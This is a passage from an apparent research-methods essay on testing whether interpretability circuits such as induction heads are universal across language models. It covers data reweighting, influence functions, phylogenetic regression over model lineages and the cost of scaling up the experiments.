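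A study should measure the mechanism and the behaviour separately, because a model may keep one without the other. Şahin and colleagues gave their models a few worked examples of tasks such as naming a country's capital, where the answer cannot be copied from the prompt. The model with weakened induction heads averaged 22.1% on 34 such tasks, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model, which tended to copy answers from the examples.

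Researchers can also change how much each token counts in training. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, calculate which changes should strengthen or weaken a given structure. They make small random variations to the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and measure how the loss on a particular token varies with the average loss. The result, called a susceptibility, estimates how the component would respond if that token counted for more. With a table χ of susceptibilities for many components and tokens,

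change in structure ≈ χ × change in data

Inverting the relation between a model's training data and its structure gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in structure. In a language model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to the tokens this method picked out made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

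Wang and Murfet's other main experiment bears more directly on shared data. They trained transformers to classify bracket sequences, using training data that two rules classify perfectly. One rule checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. Reweighting the training sequences changed the proportion of models that learned each rule. The data can therefore favour one algorithm even when both fit it perfectly, so two models trained on the same corpus may share an algorithm that they would not have learned from a different corpus.

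### Tracing a circuit to training examples

Removal experiments require a suspect. Chen and colleagues look for one by estimating how much each training passage contributed to a particular attention head:

influence of passage z = −∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ℓ(z) is the model's loss on the passage, and f measures how well the head performs its function. Both gradients (∇) are with respect to the head's weights only. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss with respect to those weights. Roughly, a passage has a large influence if training on it moves the head's weights in a direction that changes f.

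In the smallest Pythia model, the most influential 10% of passages accounted for up to half of the total influence on induction heads. Passages that strongly influenced one induction head also tended to influence the others, but not heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the most influential passages and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised induction scores by about 10% to 16% in four sizes of Pythia.

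All these models were trained on the Pile with one tokenizer. A stronger test of universality would take models trained on two different corpora and trace the same circuit to its sources in each model's training data. If both circuits came from many kinds of repetitive text, that would support convergence. If one came mostly from LaTeX and the other from legal boilerplate, removing each source in turn would show whether either circuit depends on it.

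The method estimates only a passage's direct effect on the head. An induction head relies on a previous-token head, so the method may miss a passage's contribution to the induction head when that passage helps to build the previous-token head. Chen and colleagues also traced heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those models to check the results was too expensive.

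### When retraining is impossible

Many questions concern models that only a few companies can afford to train. One option is to select released models that differ as much as possible, with at most one from each lineage. Linguists have used this approach for decades, and *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) identifies two main problems with it. First, the sample can include unrecognised relatives. For example, a well-known sample of 50 languages includes three African languages that may belong to one family. Second, after all known relatives are removed, too few cases may remain for statistics. Both problems apply to language models, since many developers do not disclose their training data and the known tokenizers come from only a handful of lineages.

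The linguist Matthew Dryer divided the world's languages into five large areas and accepted a pattern only if it held in all five. If each area had an even chance of showing the predicted pattern, all five would show it by luck about 3% of the time. With four groups, the figure is 6%. If the same test were applied to four lineages of models, even unanimous agreement would therefore not be significant at the usual 5% level.

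Another option is to keep all the models but group them by lineage, either by averaging within each lineage or fitting a regression with a separate baseline for each. This prevents ten Pythia models from counting as ten cases. However, with only four lineages, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.2 standard errors on either side of the average, and with three, 4.3, compared with about 2 in a large sample. Separate baselines also ignore relationships within a lineage, as *Computational Typology* (2025) notes for languages. For example, Code Llama is closer to Llama 2 than to Llama 3, but a single Llama baseline treats all three alike.

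A regression with a family tree uses those relationships. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models trained on more code (x) have stronger induction heads (y). The equation is the ordinary one,

y = α + βx + error

but the errors of two models are allowed to be correlated, in proportion to λ times their shared history. If λ is 0, ancestry is irrelevant and this is an ordinary regression. If λ is 1, models resemble each other as much as the tree predicts. The underlying idea is Felsenstein's. Code Llama and the chat version of Llama 2 have a common parent, so any difference between them arose after they separated and is independent of the differences among Qwen models.

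Macklin-Cordes and Round warn that estimates of λ are unreliable with fewer than about 20 species or languages. A similar statistic for yes-or-no traits, such as whether a model has a circuit, needs more than 50. Few interpretability studies include that many models.

The regression also needs a tree. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, build one from models' outputs, by analogy with genetics. They give every model the same 128 unfinished texts and sample 32 short continuations of each. If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of text g that begin with a, the similarity of two models is

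S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where the sums run over all texts and continuations. The distance between the models is −log S. For models with different tokenizers, Yax and colleagues compare the first four characters instead of the first token. They applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and it exactly recovered the known relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B.

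The trees have two weaknesses as a control for shared causes. Standard methods place every model at the tip of a branch, even though one model in the sample, Mistral 7B, is an ancestor of others. The trees also mix OPT, Pythia and Falcon models together, which Yax and colleagues attribute to similar training data from Common Crawl. Two models can therefore be close in a tree because of copied weights or shared text, and a study of universality needs to separate these causes.

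Correcting for the tree can also be circular. Two unrelated models that converged on the same mechanisms would tend to produce similar outputs, so the tree would place them close together. The correction would then remove some of the convergence the researcher hoped to find.

It is safer to base the relationships between models on developers' records, with separate tables for corpus overlap, tokenizer overlap, shared design and copied weights. The regression can then estimate how much each contributes. Separate tables also suit the network-like ancestry of models better than a single tree does. But the regression can't separate two kinds of sharing if their tables are nearly identical, for example when the pairs of models that share a corpus are the same pairs that share a tokenizer.

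A useful check for any of these methods is to leave out one model family at a time, fit the regression to the others and predict the results of the family left out. Yax and colleagues tested their predictions of benchmark scores this way, and the predicted scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores.

### From small models to large ones

A model with 300 million parameters may be too small to learn the mechanism being studied. If no run forms the circuit, the study can't show what causes it, so the researcher should train one or two pilot models first. Indirect object identification (IOI) is a reasonable choice at this size because Pythia-160M already learns it, but multi-step reasoning probably isn't.

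The influence of shared causes could also change with model size. Larger models might depend less on the quirks of a corpus because they learn more of its general structure, or they might depend more on those quirks because they have the capacity to learn them as well. Under the same assumptions as before, repeating all 24 runs with 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 1.4 million GPU-hours and cost about $4.2 million.

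A check that takes less compute is to train four larger models, two with one corpus and tokenizer and two with the other pair. This can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the tokenizer, but it shows whether the same share of the agreement remains when both change. At 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the four runs take about 330 GPU-hours, slightly more than the original 24 runs combined.

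Close agreement between models of two small sizes is weak evidence about a much larger one. In DataDecide, the accuracies of 530-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.977 with those of 1-billion-parameter models, but *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* calculated that this correlation alone could not rule out choosing the worst corpus. None of these designs include the long stages of training that frontier models go through after pretraining, and a circuit that forms in all 24 small runs may still change or disappear during those stages.
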